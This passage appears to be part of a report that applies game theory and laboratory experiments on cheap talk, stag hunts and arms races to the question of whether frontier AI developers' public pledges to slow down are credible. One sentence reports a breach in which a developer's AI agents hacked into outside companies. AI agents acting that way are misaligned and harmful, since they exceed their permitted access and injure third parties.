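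Pairs' success at coordinating without messages probably doesn't carry over to larger groups. Blume and colleagues doubt that their theoretical argument works with more than two players. In a separate experiment with nine-player minimum games, they found that people's reluctance to pay for messages hurt coordination more than it did in pairs. They also cite work by Dietmar Fehr in which two groups of three were about to merge. The players could vote to set up communication at a cost but rarely did, and the merged groups failed to coordinate.

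Groups have coordinated better when every player visibly paid to take part. Van Huyck and colleagues auctioned the right to play a median game before each round, and the groups reached the efficient outcome. Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer got the same result by charging a fixed fee. A player who has paid more than a poor equilibrium would return has no reason to aim for it, and the other players know this. Players may also want to avoid losing money they have already spent.

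### A promise compared with the last thing a player did

Companies can judge a rival by its past behavior as well as its words. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared these two sources of information. They ran 13 sessions of 20 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each participant played ten rounds of a stag hunt, ten of a prisoner's dilemma and ten of chicken, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Partners changed every round.

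In some sessions, one member of each pair announced what she intended to do. In others, her partner saw what she had done in the previous round against somebody else. In a third set, her partner received neither kind of information.

| | Cooperated: no information | Cooperated: message | Cooperated: last action seen | Message matched action | Last action matched action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
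| Stag hunt | 61% | 84% | 76% | 89% | 80% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% | 63% | 72% |
| Chicken | 54% | 56% | 63% | 54% | 67% |

Messages were a better guide than past actions in the stag hunt, but a worse one in the other two games. Messages varied widely in reliability across games because players had more incentive to be honest in some than in others. The reliability of past actions varied less, since a player had chosen them for an earlier payoff and could not take them back.

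In the stag hunt, messages also helped paired players choose the same action. Players with messages cooperated 84 per cent of the time. At that rate, random pairing would have produced matching actions in 72 per cent of pairs, but the actions matched in 84 per cent. When players saw past actions, 67 per cent of pairs matched, hardly more than the 63 per cent expected by chance.

This advantage for words is uncertain, because only three sessions tested each treatment of the stag hunt and the differences between messages and past actions were not statistically significant. Players who chose the fallback also got 55 points whatever others did, so nobody gained by making a false promise. If a racing developer gains from a rival's restraint, its words lose some of their advantage over its past actions, because a record of those actions does not depend on its honesty in the same way.

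Past actions were informative mainly because people are consistent. In the stag hunt, players who had cooperated in the previous round cooperated again 87 per cent of the time if they knew a partner might see that earlier choice, and 81 per cent of the time if they were unobserved. Observation may have made past actions slightly more predictive, but most of their predictive value was present even when nobody was watching.

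In the prisoner's dilemma, speakers who promised to cooperate did so a surprising 51 per cent of the time, although they could have earned more by defecting. Speakers in Charness's version kept only 10 per cent of such promises. The Pittsburgh players had less to gain by betraying a cooperative partner, which raised their payoff from 70 points to 80, compared with a rise from 90 pesetas to 120 in Charness's version. Each point was worth a 1 per cent chance of winning a dollar, so the betrayal earned them an extra 10 cents on average. Players also cooperated 60 per cent of the time with partners they had seen cooperate, but only 21 per cent of the time with partners they had seen defect.

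More information does not always increase cooperation. Duffy and Feltovich cite a repeated group experiment by Rick Wilson and Jane Sell in which players contributed to a common pool. Contributions were lower when players could only talk, or could only see what others had contributed, than when they could do neither. When they could do both, contributions were about as high as with neither. In a group, players who see what others contribute can find that they are giving less than hoped.

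AI developers see only part of each other's conduct, such as which models a rival has released and what it has published about their safety. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal more. Even a complete record would be a weaker guide to future conduct than it was in the Pittsburgh experiment, where the payoffs were the same in every round. A developer that kept a safeguard on last year's model may find the same safeguard much more expensive to keep on the next one.

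## Rivals who would race whatever the others did

In the two-player experiments, both players could see each other's payoffs, so each had to guess only what the other would do. An AI developer whose rival promises restraint must also worry that the rival may not be in a stag hunt at all. The rival may be a committed racer, a developer that prefers to race even if it is sure that everyone else will restrain themselves, for instance because it is close to a breakthrough or its leaders think the danger is exaggerated.

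Alice could make Bob reliable by trusting him if he would keep his word once he felt trusted, but a committed racer breaks its promise whether or not anyone believes the promise.

### Why a committed racer makes the same pledge

A developer that would race whatever its rivals did still gains from their restraint, as every ordinary developer does, so it makes the same costless pledge. Economists call this pooling. Because both types make the pledge, hearing it doesn't change a rival's estimate of which type it faces.

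Players with hidden preferences sometimes reveal them instead of pooling. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) studies players who want to coordinate but privately favor different outcomes. In the equilibria it singles out, they reveal which outcome they prefer and never fail to coordinate. A false report could lead such a player to the outcome she likes less, but a developer committed to racing does not face that risk when it promises restraint.

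Even if committed racers make the same pledge as ordinary developers, the pledge can be safe to act on when committed racers are rare. If ordinary developers always keep their word and committed racers never do, a developer with Aumann's payoffs should restrain itself as long as committed racers make up less than one in eight of the rivals it might face. That threshold falls quickly if ordinary developers also sometimes break their word.

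| How often ordinary developers keep their word | Largest tolerable share of committed racers |
|---|---|
| Always | 12.5% |
| 94%, as in Barcelona's three stag hunts together | 6.9% |
| 89%, as in Barcelona with Aumann's payoffs | 1.4% |
| 87.5% or less | None |

These limits apply to a single rival. A developer that needs three rivals to show restraint can tolerate only about a 4 per cent chance that any given one is a committed racer, even if the ordinary rivals are perfectly reliable.

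### How fear of a few racers can spread

That calculation assumes only two kinds of developer. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that a much smaller share of committed racers can ruin cooperation when rivals differ by degrees.

In their model, two countries decide simultaneously whether to arm. Arming costs a country *c*, an amount only that country knows. If only one country arms, it gains *µ* and the other loses *d*.

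| | Other holds back | Other arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −*d* |
| Arm | *µ* − *c* | −*c* |

A country whose cost is below *µ* is a committed racer. Every other country would rather that neither side armed, but would arm if it expected its opponent to, because *d* is larger than any country's cost. The spillover condition holds for every country, because if the opponent holds back, a country that arms gains *µ* and a country that does not arm avoids losing *d*.

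A made-up example shows how fear spreads. Suppose *d* is 10, *µ* is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, so that one country in twenty is a committed racer. A country that sees a 5 per cent chance of facing an armed opponent does better to arm if its cost is below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.88. That is true of 11 per cent of countries, which raises the chance of facing an armed opponent to 11 per cent and makes arming worthwhile for 18 per cent. Repeating the step gives 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, until every country arms, although nineteen in twenty would have preferred that nobody did.

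Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is that *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of countries with costs of *c* or less. When it holds, universal arming is the only equilibrium without communication, however rare the committed racers are.

The spread stops if too few countries are nearly committed racers. In the example, if no country had a cost between 0.4 and 0.88, only the original 5 per cent would arm. This is why the calculation with two kinds of developer gave a more reassuring result. AI developers probably differ by degree, since they vary in funding, how far behind they are and how seriously they take the danger.

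The spread also depends on neither country knowing the other's cost. If everybody knew that one country's cost was above 0.88, that country could hold back, and its opponent, unless it was a committed racer, could safely do the same. So only one side would need to make its incentives plain.

### Why some countries admit to being tough

Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race always follows when both countries send a costless message, "Dove" or "Hawk", before deciding whether to arm. A country that hears "Hawk" is inclined to arm in self-defense, so aggressive countries would rather say "Dove", and the message then fails to distinguish them from peaceful ones.

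In the arrangement that works, the countries in the middle say "Hawk":

| Country | Message | If the other says "Dove" | If the other says "Hawk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs, including all committed racers) | "Dove" | Arms | Arms |
| Fairly tough | "Hawk" | Arms | Holds back |
| Normal (highest costs) | "Dove" | Holds back | Arms |

Committed racers still send the peaceful message, "Dove". Fairly tough countries are candid and send "Hawk". They will arm against most opponents but would hold back if they were sure the other side would too, so they want to match the opponent's choice as well as keep it unarmed. "Dove" would make the opponent more likely to hold back, but they send "Hawk", which usually provokes it to arm, because it removes the uncertainty about what the opponent will do.

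With the numbers above, the fairly tough countries are those with costs between about 1.5 and 2.9. The table shows what three countries can expect from each plan.

| Cost of arming | Say "Hawk", arm unless the other says it too | Say "Dove", then arm | Say "Dove", arm only if the other says "Hawk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.83 | **−0.74** | −2.07 |
| 2 | **−1.66** | −1.74 | −2.24 |
| 6 | −4.99 | −5.74 | **−2.91** |

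The country with a cost of 1 can arm cheaply against everybody, so it says "Dove" to catch as many opponents unarmed as possible. Arming is so expensive for the country with a cost of 6 that it would rather risk being caught unarmed than provoke anybody by saying "Hawk". The country with a cost of 2 fears being caught unarmed more than it minds the expense of arming, so it says "Hawk", which spares it that expense when it meets another Hawk. Two Hawks can safely hold back because a country committed to racing would have said "Dove".

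The Hawks' honesty also helps the normal countries. After both sides have said "Dove", each knows that the other is either very tough or normal, and not in between. The resulting gap in costs stops fear from spreading.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of an arms race approaches zero as committed racers become rarer. The same example, with smaller values of *µ* for the lower rows, gives an idea of how rare they have to be:

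| Committed racers | Neither arms, without talk | Neither arms, with talk | Only one arms, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Never | 44% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | Never | 65% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Never | 86% | 10% |

Talk is much better than an inevitable arms race, but it leaves peaceful countries exposed. In the top row, 19 per cent of countries say "Dove" and then arm, although only 5 per cent are committed racers. The others that do so would have preferred mutual restraint but arm out of fear.

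### What the result requires

This game satisfies the spillover condition, which seems to contradict the claim by Baliga and Morris that talk cannot help such players. They reasoned that every speaker would choose the statement most likely to make her rival cooperate. The fairly tough countries do not, because they accept a more hostile opponent in exchange for knowing what it will do. So Aumann's premise is true of every country in the arms race, but his conclusion does not follow. In their 2002 published version, Baliga and Morris state their results for games in which only one player has private information, and treat the two-sided case through examples.

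Costless pledges cannot identify the committed racers. Baliga and Sjöström show that unless an arms race is certain, committed racers will sometimes arm while peaceful opponents do not. Their example is the Anglo-German naval accord of 1935, which limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Britain thought trusting Hitler was worth the risk, and Hitler signed with no intention of complying.

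The result also requires everybody to understand an odd code, in which two hostile messages lead to peace and a single hostile message leads to an arms race. Babbling is still an equilibrium, and so is a less successful version of the code, in which countries avoid an arms race only about half the time even when almost none of them are committed racers.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI developers badly. It treats the countries' costs as unrelated, but the same technical advance can tempt every developer to race at once. It also assumes that saying "Hawk" has no penalty, but a developer that announced it would race unless its rivals announced the same would probably draw objections from customers and regulators. It may therefore prefer to say "Dove" even if it is only fairly tough.

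### When only one player knows the game

McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, tested what people do when one of them may be facing a prisoner's dilemma. She paired 150 participants at Appalachian State University and had each decide whether to enter a market or stay out, where staying out was the efficient action. One member of each pair knew whether the round was a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The other knew only which game was more likely, at odds of 70 to 30. In some sessions, the informed player first announced what they intended to do.

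| | Both stay out | Stays out alone | Enters alone | Both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Riskier stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Safer stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each pair played the dilemma mixed with one of the two stag hunts. The riskier stag hunt satisfies the spillover condition, because a player who enters gets 3 if the other stays out and 2 if the other also enters. In the safer one, a player who enters does better if the other enters too.

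Suppose the uninformed player hears that a stag hunt is more likely, and expects her partner to stay out in every stag hunt and enter in every dilemma. She then averages 2.8 points if she stays out. If she enters, she averages 1.3 points with the safer stag hunt and 2.7 with the riskier one. Restraint is therefore barely worthwhile with the riskier stag hunt.

The table shows how often both players stayed out:

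| The uninformed player hears that | Riskier, silent | Riskier, with talk | Safer, silent | Safer, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stag hunt is likelier | 42% | 32% | 35% | 85% |
| A dilemma is likelier | 25% | 16% | 6% | 68% |

Talk did not help in the riskier version, and the apparent decline was not statistically significant. Informed players promised to stay out in 75 per cent of stag hunts and 44 per cent of dilemmas, so a promise gave listeners some information about which game they were in. At those rates, hearing one should raise a listener's confidence that she is in a stag hunt from 70 to 80 per cent. But when a stag hunt was more likely, informed players kept only 64 per cent of their promises, so a listener could expect 2.56 points from staying out and at least 2.64 from entering. Informed players did not benefit from talk in dilemmas either, earning an average of 3.1 points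 a round in silence and 2.9 when they could talk.

In the safer version, informed players promised restraint almost as often in dilemmas (87 per cent) as in stag hunts (91 per cent), so their promises revealed little about which game they were playing. Talk still worked very well because few informed players behaved like committed racers. Even in dilemmas, they stayed out of the race 67 per cent of the time.

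The players had a reason not to cheat that the payoff table does not show. Partners stayed together for 16 rounds and swapped roles every four, so a player who cheated had to face her victim again. McDaniel accepts that this probably exaggerates the benefit of talk. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, where partners changed, speakers kept only a tenth of their promises. The safer and riskier stag hunts also differ in the incentive to be honest, and McDaniel could not tell whether that or the risk mattered more.

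### The arms race game in the laboratory

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested a simplified version of Baliga and Sjöström's game on 160 people at the University of Birmingham. Each played once with an anonymous partner, so nobody had a reputation to protect. For each session of 20 people, the instructions specified 10 per cent committed racers, 40 per cent fairly aggressive players and 50 per cent normal ones. Players knew these shares and their own type, but not their partner's.

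If both players held back, each got 14 points, with each point worth 50 pence. A player who held back while the other armed got 3. A committed racer got 16 for arming alone and 11 if both armed, so she did better by arming whatever the other player did. A fairly aggressive player got 13.9 for arming alone and 8.9 if both armed, so she did slightly better by holding back if the other player did too.

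Half the participants could exchange typed messages with their partner for three minutes before deciding. Khan also varied the normal players' cost of arming, so that the multiplier condition held for only half the participants.

| | Armed, without chat | Armed, with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier condition fails | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Multiplier condition holds | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The multiplier condition made no significant difference. Khan suggests that participants did not follow the long chain of beliefs about beliefs that drives the contagion. The stakes may also have been too small, since even when the condition held, a normal player who expected all the other types to arm would have earned only about 8 pence more by arming than by holding back.

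Chat had a very large effect, more than Baliga and Sjöström's theory can explain. Based on the shares stated in the instructions, each group of 40 contained four committed racers, but only three people armed, so at least one committed racer must have given up money by holding back. The 16 fairly aggressive players in each group needed to be over 98 per cent sure that their partner would hold back before restraint would earn them more than arming, yet at least 13 of them held back.

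People seem to have cared about something besides the points, perhaps fairness or a promise they had just made. In a three-minute private conversation, each person has time to answer the other's doubts. A company's public pledge does not give a rival that chance, and the people who break it may never have spoken to the people who relied on it.

### What a refusal to pledge reveals

A calculating developer that is committed to racing would still promise restraint, since it loses nothing by promising and might persuade a rival to hold back. Refusing to promise is therefore not a sign of a committed racer, and in Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, open hostility proves that the speaker is not one. A country that has said "Dove" should still arm when it hears "Hawk", because the opponent who says "Hawk" is fairly tough and arms against Doves. Baliga and Sjöström point out that Ronald Reagan's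 hostility to the Soviet Union did not stop him from later concluding successful arms control talks with it.

McDaniel's participants were less devious, and a refusal to stay out was usually bad news. In the riskier version, when a stag hunt was more likely, informed players stayed out 27 per cent of the time after announcing that they would enter, compared with 64 per cent after promising to stay out. Players announced that they would enter in 56 per cent of dilemmas but only 25 per cent of stag hunts, so the announcement should have lowered a listener's confidence that she was in a stag hunt from 70 to 51 per cent, nearly twice the change that a promise justified.

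Refusals of this kind also make other developers' pledges more believable. Suppose one developer in five is a committed racer. With Aumann's payoffs, that is too many for pledges to be safe to act on if every developer makes one. But if half the committed racers are too honest to pledge, only one in nine of the developers who pledge is a committed racer. A listener who trusts the ordinary developers can then be 89 per cent sure that a pledge is sincere, which is just enough to justify restraint.

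This works only if ordinary developers rarely refuse to pledge. A company may refuse because its lawyers worry about antitrust law, or because it intends to show restraint but doubts it can meet the exact terms. If half the ordinary developers also refused for such reasons, the share of committed racers among those who pledged would return to one in five.

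## Whether frontier AI developers face a stag hunt

The arithmetic about committed racers assumes that the other developers would hold back if they were sure of their rivals. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so," and Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange.

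Both answers describe a stag hunt, but they are cheap talk. Better evidence must come from what developers gain and lose by racing, and from how their situation differs from that of the volunteers in Manchester and Barcelona.

### Whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium

Mutual cooperation was an equilibrium in the stag hunt experiments because the experimenters chose payoffs that made it one. Early models of AI races have no such equilibrium. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster.

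Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 1, nobody knows anyone's capability, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, and disaster follows half the time. If both chose full safety, they would do twice as well, because each would still win half the races. But either could then gain by cutting its own safety a little. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

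The model has the logic of a prisoner's dilemma. It has only one symmetric equilibrium for any given set of parameter values, so there is no second one that a promise could help developers coordinate on.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, also describe a race to the bottom with a single equilibrium. Their definition of the problem is looser, though. A company defects because of what it *expects* the others to do, which leaves room for a stag hunt. They list five factors that favor cooperation, and each has a counterpart in Aumann's game:

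| Factor | Counterpart in Aumann's game |
|---|---|
| High trust | The probability *p* that the rival restrains |
| Large shared gain from cooperating | The 9 for joint restraint |
| Small loss from cooperating alone | The 0 for a lone restrainer |
| Small gain from exploiting a cooperator | The 8 for a lone racer |
| Large shared loss from mutual defection | The 7 for a joint race |

An unbonded pledge can work only on the first.

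Verbal descriptions, including the press's talk of a prisoner's dilemma, rarely show which game the actors are playing. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.1 match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six simple games. On average, a risk fitted three of them. The researchers had told the model to be inclusive, so some of the overlap comes from that instruction.

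### A model in which the danger decides the game

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives the game from the firms' profits. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is its accumulated past speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

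There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk never falls and may rise as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A* − β*B*)

where α and β are positive and α is larger. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, while equal progress by both raises both profits. *Pacing* means advancing at speed *g*, level with the threshold.

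The firms' behavior depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive once the firms race past the threshold. If the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant rate.

| Hazard | Which plans are equilibria | What talk could do |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing | Nothing, because both firms prefer to race |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | Help the firms settle on pacing |
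| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing | Little, because racing already defeats itself |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in each firm's profits if both race instead of pacing. When the hazard is below this cutoff, the firms face no dilemma because they get the outcome they want, while other people bear much of the danger. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets by racing, whatever its rival does. When the hazard is above this cutoff, a firm slightly ahead does better to pace for a while, even if its rival always races.

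Only the middle region resembles a stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is 0.9, two evenly matched firms at the threshold each get 0.400 if both pace forever and 0.345 if both race forever, measured as discounted profits relative to their starting rate of profit. But a firm that slows down alone earns less. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up.

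### Which region developers are in

Suppose joint racing makes each developer's profits grow by 20 percentage points a year more than pacing would. Mutual pacing is then an equilibrium only if the hazard exceeds 0.2 a year, or about an 18 per cent chance of disaster each year. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, base their model on a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. Spread over five years, that is a hazard of only about 0.03 a year. Developers who cared only about profit would race at that level of risk, regardless of any pledges.

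If the people in charge considered a disaster ten times as bad as losing the company, for example because they might die in it, a hazard of 0.03 would weigh roughly as much as 0.3, and pacing would become an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh agree that pacing would be easier to support if firms took social losses into account. Their model probably also exaggerates the attraction of racing, since it lets profits grow exponentially for as long as the firms survive.

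Whether developers face a stag hunt depends heavily on whether their leaders believe what they say about catastrophe. The laboratory rates overstate how likely developers are to coordinate, because participants in Manchester and Barcelona already knew that mutual cooperation would pay them the most.

Developers can also wait too long to pause. In the pacing equilibrium, evenly matched firms that have overshot the threshold pause until safety catches up, but only if the overshoot is small. One unit of time is how long joint racing takes to multiply profits by 2.7. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers above, the firms prefer to keep racing if the pause would have to last more than about an eighth of a unit. A pledge that would have worked early may therefore come when restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

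However, developers may be able to make restraint feasible without trusting each other more, by making faster progress on safety. Both cutoffs fall as *g* rises, so pacing becomes sustainable at a lower level of danger. Doubling the distance that safety research covers, from *g* = 0.4 to *g* = 0.8, would reduce both cutoffs to a third of their original values.

### Seeing what a rival does

Those equilibria assume that each firm sees the other's capability immediately and responds to cheating at once. If each firm instead had to choose a permanent speed without seeing its rival's, then in the same example a firm would get 0.417 by racing while its rival paced, more than the 0.400 it would get if both paced. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt, even with the same technology and the same danger.

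Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain as the lag between building a model and deploying it grows. If a firm can either race from the start or pace until it sees its rival racing, their formulas imply that it should pace only if it is at least about 42 per cent sure that its rival will pace, when the lag is a tenth of a unit of time. With a lag of half a unit, it needs to be 94 per cent sure, and beyond about 0.6 of a unit it should race even if it is certain that its rival will pace.

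Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information, since the teams in their model are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But those teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do, so learning that a rival is close behind can only tempt them to cut corners. Developers who can respond to a breach can use the same information when they do.

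*Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot restart once they stop. When a firm benefits from stopping only if its rival also stops, Fudenberg and Koh call the problem "coordination, not competition". If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, every equilibrium ends the race by a definite point. If detection is slow, the firms may race until disaster strikes. When firms also doubt each other's rationality, they are certain to race until disaster if trust is low, but may either do so or stop early if trust is intermediate. Faster detection can even do harm at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

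### Whether the race has a finishing line

Models of rivalry between states add a prize for coming first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous that each state would rather cooperate if the other did. The paper therefore calls the race a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt.

Roussel and colleagues find that this holds only for some combinations of danger and rivalry. When catastrophe would be severe enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other. When winning matters more, both race. In between, some combinations produce a trust game, while in others the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Its result is nevertheless less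 favorable to a moratorium than that of *The Manhattan Trap*.

The models give conflicting results for close races. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to race peaks when the two sides are evenly matched, because a little less caution can decide who wins. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, evenly matched firms are the ones that can slow down together. The results differ because the first model has states competing for a prize, while the second has firms that earn profits for as long as they survive.

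Askell and colleagues thought in 2019 that the case for a definite finishing line remained speculative and that companies might compete to stay ahead indefinitely. The possibility of a finishing line is harder to dismiss now. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' petition, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If a developer expects the first company to do so to stay ahead permanently, it has a strong reason to race even when its rival holds back. Laboratory stag hunts leave out that reason, which again makes their results too optimistic.

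### Whether a racer wants its rivals to hold back

Fudenberg and Koh build the spillover condition into the profit function, since β is positive and a rival's progress always lowers a firm's profit. In the example with fixed speeds, a racing firm gets 0.345 if its rival races and 0.417 if its rival paces, so it has a motive to falsely promise restraint.

A racing developer might sometimes prefer its rivals to race too, however. Journalists and regulators would know whom to blame if it alone dropped a safeguard, but the blame would be shared if every developer did. If blame lowered a lone racer's payoff by 2 points in Aumann's table, it would remove the motive for a false promise, as would retaliation of that size. The critical belief would also fall from 87.5 to 70 per cent.

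Frontier AI developers plausibly face a stag hunt over safeguards that outsiders can see, such as publishing test results before a release. A stag hunt is much less plausible for the pace of research, which outsiders can barely observe. Carelessness at one developer also threatens its rivals, because an accident there could lead to regulation of all of them.

A company may also dislike a rival's safeguards because they show that such safeguards are practicable. A regulator that sees three companies testing their models thoroughly can ask the fourth why it doesn't, so the fourth might prefer that nobody started. But this objection applies to particular safeguards that a law could copy, and a company that wants to get ahead would still be pleased to see its rivals slow down.

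A laggard may also benefit from a leader's progress. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants can free-ride on the leader's research and learn about the market from its experience. A developer that relies on copying might not want the leader to stop, and so has less reason to lure it into restraint with a false pledge. But such a developer also has less to gain from mutual restraint, so its honesty would be of limited help.

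Armstrong and colleagues mention, but do not analyze, teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Such a team might not want its rival to be careful. This description hardly fits companies that would lose their own profits in the disaster.

So the spillover condition probably holds for most pledges to slow down, which makes the games with spillovers more relevant than the overly hopeful ones with a fixed fallback. In the games with spillovers, talk mostly failed in Manchester and mostly worked in Barcelona.

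### Whether developers speak before they decide

Charness ran one game in two orders, with speakers sending their message either before or after they acted. Speakers kept 96 per cent of the promises they made before acting, but only 57 per cent of their claims to have already cooperated were true.

By the time a developer's chief executive speaks, the company has already made many expensive decisions. According to Axios, the AI buildout is the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and about 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A company that has bought chips cannot easily get its money back.

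But a company that has bought chips can still choose what to do with them, unlike a subject who has filled in one of Charness's decision sheets. It could train a more dangerous model, serve existing customers or run safety experiments. The purchase matters mainly because it changes the payoffs. If restraint left chips idle and that took more than 1 point off a developer's payoff in Aumann's table, joint restraint would bring the developer less than the 8 it could get by racing alone. The developer would then be a committed racer and would break its pledge, even if it had made the pledge in good faith before the chips arrived.

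Training runs are easier to reverse. Altman said that the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents hacked into outside companies, forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The pause shows that a developer can change course after it has started, which Charness's speakers could not do. It doesn't show that OpenAI would stop to coordinate with rivals, because OpenAI was responding to an emergency and not to a rival's promise.

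His reversed order most closely matches a claim about something a company has already done, such as "we tested this model properly before we released it". A promise about a model that nobody has begun to train is much closer to the ordinary order. Many pledges fall between the two.

A rival that can't tell whether a company has already decided what to do has to allow for both possibilities when it hears a pledge. Suppose undecided companies keep their word as often as Charness's first speakers did, and companies that have already decided are as honest as his speakers who had already acted. With his payoffs, a listener should stop trusting pledges once more than about a quarter of them come from companies that have already decided. Pledges from developers as a group should therefore be less reliable than those of Charness's first speakers but more reliable than those of speakers who had already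 acted.

### Higher stakes

In the Barcelona experiment, a speaker with a trusting partner lost 10 pesetas, about 7 US cents, by breaking her promise. A developer may have billions of dollars at stake. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the critical belief unchanged, but people's discomfort at lying doesn't grow in proportion. Discomfort that outweighs a few cents may have little effect on a developer's decision, so laboratory rates probably overstate how honest developers would be.

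A company can also go bankrupt, whereas a volunteer who trusted the wrong partner only earned nothing for a round. If being left behind would ruin a developer, the payoff of 0 for restraining alone is too high. Lowering it to −10 would raise the critical belief from 87.5 to 94 per cent.

The shared danger should work in the opposite direction. If it takes another 3 points from both developers whenever either races, joint restraint still brings 9, but racing alone now brings 5, joint racing 4 and restraining alone −3. The critical belief then falls to 64 per cent.

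People may not respond to danger as this calculation assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the participant's own risk of a setback if she won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

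Participants chose the unsafe option just as often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90 per cent. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The setback harmed only the person who took the risk, so the game omits the shared catastrophe that gives AI developers a common interest. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people will be more careful with a more frightening technology.

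### Meeting the same rivals again

The volunteers in Manchester and Barcelona changed partners every round, but AI developers face the same few competitors for years, so the laboratory rates are probably too pessimistic. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat to race forever after any breach can sustain pacing if the hazard is not too high and both firms prefer pacing to a permanent race. The threat is believable because once one firm races, the other does best to race as well.

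Repetition can also entrench a race. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after the other player had chosen unsafely. Participants who chose unsafely in the first round also tended to do so more often later. Those who were behind seemed more willing to take risks, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance.

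In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a developer that falls behind races until it catches up, and the leader accepts this because the two will then pace together. But a public promise to "slow down" doesn't specify whether catching up is allowed, so the laggard would appear to the public, and perhaps to the leader's own board, to be breaking its word even if it didn't mean to.

Developers may have fewer chances to retaliate than their long acquaintance suggests. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once, with less reason to cooperate. If one breach could put a company permanently ahead, its rivals' threat to stop cooperating afterwards would do little to deter it. The anonymous experiments understate how much cooperation to expect in a slow race where breaches are discovered, but they may be about right for a fast one.

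Charness's speakers were also anonymous, whereas developers make pledges under their own names and can damage their reputations by breaking them. Askell and colleagues expect companies that release unsafe products to lose customers' trust, but note that customers can rarely judge how safe an AI system is. The experiments therefore understate how well pledges would work for safeguards whose absence customers would notice. Anonymity matters less for pledges to slow internal research, because customers are less likely to notice if a developer breaks them.

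### Promises made by organizations

Each volunteer made her own promise, decided whether to keep it and collected the payoff. In a company, different people may do each of these things. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. But their published comments are personal and, according to a note above them, "do not necessarily represent any company's views". A company's finance department can plan for a faster race even if its chief scientist sincerely wants to slow down.

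The laboratory rates are therefore too optimistic, since a listener has to trust both the speaker and everyone who could overrule her. Even if each chief executive kept her word 94 per cent of the time, a 10 per cent chance that her board would overrule her would reduce the rate to about 85 per cent, below the critical belief in Aumann's game.

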